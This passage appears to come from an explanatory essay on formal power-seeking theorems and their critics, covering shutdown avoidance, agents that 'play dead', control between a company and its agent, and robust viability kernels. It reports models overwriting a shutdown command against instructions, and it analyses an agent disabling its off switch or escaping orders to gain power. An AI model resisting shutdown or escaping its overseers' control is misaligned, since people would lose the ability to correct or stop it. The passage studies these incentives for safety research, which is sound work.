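Turner and colleagues do not claim to have closed this gap. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against people who cite the theorems as proof of catastrophe than against the theorems themselves.

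Another objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, even if a different action would better serve most rearrangements of that goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of these acts' true moral values, one of the three bad acts would rank highest, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to do any of them. Designers likewise choose and test goals rather than drawing them from an orbit of rearrangements.

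Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish it, because how often designers get the reward wrong, and in what way, is a question about training.

Thorstad (2026) also describes a counterargument that uses the theorem itself. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, which would give us an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, but this reply rejects counting states, which the original argument that agents will avoid shutdown depends on.

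The data agent example has a problem like Dreamland's. If we split D into ten states, one for each error message the dead service might display, and give each state its own random reward, the share of goals for which losing the data is the best long-run outcome rises from 35% to 86%. The share rises because the calculation includes a huge number of goals that depend heavily on which message appears, not because the choice of error messages makes agents destructive. Real goals tend to assign similar values to similar states, and a count of goals is useful only if it reflects this.

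### What random desires do favour

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Gallow assumes that every outcome has the same average value, that each outcome's value is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that the values are independent. In a one-off decision between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. The data agent with γ close to 0 is an example.

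Even so, Gallow finds some biases. If the values are also normally distributed with equal spread, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

A second bias appears when decisions come in sequence. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent random draws, the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten, because it takes the first prize only if that prize is worth more than any of the others. The same effect makes the far-sighted data agent less likely to delete its backup.

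In many simple decisions, the agent is also more likely than not to keep its present desires, because it expects to make better choices, judged by those desires, if they stay the same. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Roulette opens up more possible later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Like the possible reachable set, this kind of counting includes options the agent may not live to use.

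One choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. The biases can also conflict. An early act that leads to more choices belongs to more plans, which favours it, but it may leave more to chance, which counts against it. When asked about a particular case, Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

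Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the step before the counting. It argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and tests whether existing accounts can support the thesis. On the other side, *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid distributions over goals. It treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the system's persistence. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behaviour. For example, an agent may have some reason to disable its off switch but a much stronger reason to leave it alone.

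### Trained agents

A forecast for a real system has to start from its training. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats the usefulness of power as an empirical matter. Money, computing power and influence help with a very wide range of objectives, so an agent that plans well should notice this. But Carlsmith adds that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe, and may produce agents that never consider seeking power.

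*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the symmetry argument to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Many of these goals agree about familiar situations but differ about states the agent has never visited. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent facing a new choice between shutting down and continuing is likely to avoid shutdown, because most of the goals consistent with its training favour continuing.

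This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because the argument no longer assumes that every rearrangement of the goal is possible. The argument still depends on how the agent extends its goal to unfamiliar states. If training teaches the agent a general preference for accepting shutdown, the rewards of those states cannot be rearranged freely. The result is more worrying if the agent learns only which buttons to press in the test environment.

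In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still shut down if its environment is slightly different in use. They represent shutdown as a set of states the agent cannot leave.

Their first result concerns agents that nearly maximise a known reward. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best score then shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". Two environments are similar if their rewards and transitions behave in nearly the same way, so splitting one state into two near-copies counts as a small change.

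Playing dead means stopping in a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, such as a paused program that can wake itself. Adding such a state may change the environment by an arbitrarily small amount, yet an agent that stops there can score almost as well as before and never shut down. Before relying on the theorem, a company would have to show that the agent cannot restart itself after being switched off.

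The second result covers language models and does not require a reward. The state is a numerical representation of the text so far and other information about the situation, and the actions are the pieces of text the model can write next. If the model's inputs in use differ only slightly from those in testing, the probability that it shuts down can fall by only a limited amount.

Both results are about the transfer of good behaviour that testers have already established, and neither explains how to produce it. Under both results, an agent can also resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision to switch it off, as long as it shuts down later. Gunter and colleagues do not contradict Krakovna and Kramar, who study larger changes between training and use.

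Training may also favour habits that help across many tasks. A system could learn to acquire access or avoid interruption if doing so helped in most of its training tasks, but it could also lose these habits if graders penalised them in most tasks. We might be able to tell which will happen by examining the training tasks, but not by counting possible goals.

Experiments on existing models usually look at behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes refusal to shut down as one stand-in for power-seeking. In one test, models working through a series of maths problems were told partway to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Overwriting the command keeps the model's options open, so it fits the label of power-seeking. But we can't infer the motive from this behaviour, since a model trying only to finish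 the remaining problems would have done the same.

### Power with several agents

The theorems describe one agent in an environment that does not adapt to it. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when POWER-seeking policies disempower others. One way to extend POWER is to measure how well each party could do, on average over its own possible goals, given how the others behave.

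Suppose the company can act only through the data agent, and the agent reliably follows orders. In state A, with γ close to 1, the company's POWER is then 0.739, the figure found earlier for an agent that chooses for itself. If the agent instead follows its own goal, the company gets whatever suits the agent, and its POWER depends on how the two sets of goals are related:

| Company's goal compared with the agent's | Company's POWER when the agent decides |
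|---|---|
| **Identical** | 0.739 |
| **Unrelated** | 0.5 |
| **Exactly opposed** | 0.261 |

In the opposed case, the company's reward in each state is 1 minus the agent's. In the middle row, which matters most for AI safety, neither side wants to frustrate the other, but whichever side decides has POWER of 0.739 and the other has 0.5. An agent bound by the company's orders would therefore gain 0.239 POWER by escaping them, and the company would lose the same amount.

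This makes control worth competing for even when the goals do not conflict. The calculation assumes an extreme case in which one side makes every decision. If the company could also restore backups itself, it would keep some of its POWER whatever the agent did. The model also leaves out bargaining, trade and the losses from a fight, any of which might make cooperation the better choice.

### Power as plans that survive surprises

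Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that discussions of power-seeking mix up different kinds of power. *Resource control* is control over things that matter to people, such as money, energy and other people's decisions. *Goal-agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to POWER. *Goal-robust power* is being able to achieve one particular goal in varying circumstances.

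Their example of goal-robust power is two people taking a bus to an airport, only one of whom can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down. Money gives that traveller power because it makes the plan harder to upset. A chess player who takes control of the centre gains power in a similar way, without yet knowing which moves will win.

Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek this kind of power, but they are much less sure that this leads to resource control. A system that wants to calculate digits of π might seize chip factories, but supporting an economy that keeps inventing and making chips might be safer for it. They personally estimate a probability of about 25% that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but this number is not a result of the argument.

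They write that, at its limit, goal-robust power means getting what you want "come what may". Control theory makes this guarantee exact. For a goal the agent has to reach, such as the airport, the matching set is the guaranteed capture basin. For a condition it has to maintain, the set is the robust viability kernel.

An agent therefore often seeks goal-robust power by moving into one of these sets rather than enlarging it. If the state records how much money the traveller has, earning the taxi fare moves the traveller into a fixed capture basin. In a less detailed state that omits money, the same event adds the taxi as a new action and so enlarges the basin.

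Most plans fall short of the limit, so a yes-or-no set captures only part of the idea. One remedy is to measure the largest disturbance a plan can withstand. The vehicle 30 m from a wall, with brakes of 8 m/s², can withstand a push of about 1.3 m/s² at 20 m/s and 4.25 m/s² at 15 m/s. Driving more slowly gives it more power to avoid the wall, but people wouldn't usually call that a bid for control.

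The same method can compare positions when the goal is unknown. The data example has fifteen non-empty sets of states, each of which could be a condition that someone wants. From A, the agent can guarantee reaching and then permanently maintaining seven of them. From B (running, no backup), it can do so for five, all among those seven. Deleting the backup therefore loses the agent two conditions, "a backup exists" and "the data exist". Inclusion ranks A above B, but counting would again mislead, because D would rank above both with eight.

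If the goal is known, kernels can also help predict whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a switched-off agent behaves as if it always waited. An agent that wants only the data to exist loses nothing by being switched off in A, because the data are just as safe if it waits. An agent that also wants outages to last no more than one step loses something, because somebody has to restore the service after each fault. If people might switch it off at any time and nobody else would restore the service, its robust kernel is empty. It could regain its guarantee either by disabling the switch or by training someone else to restore the service.
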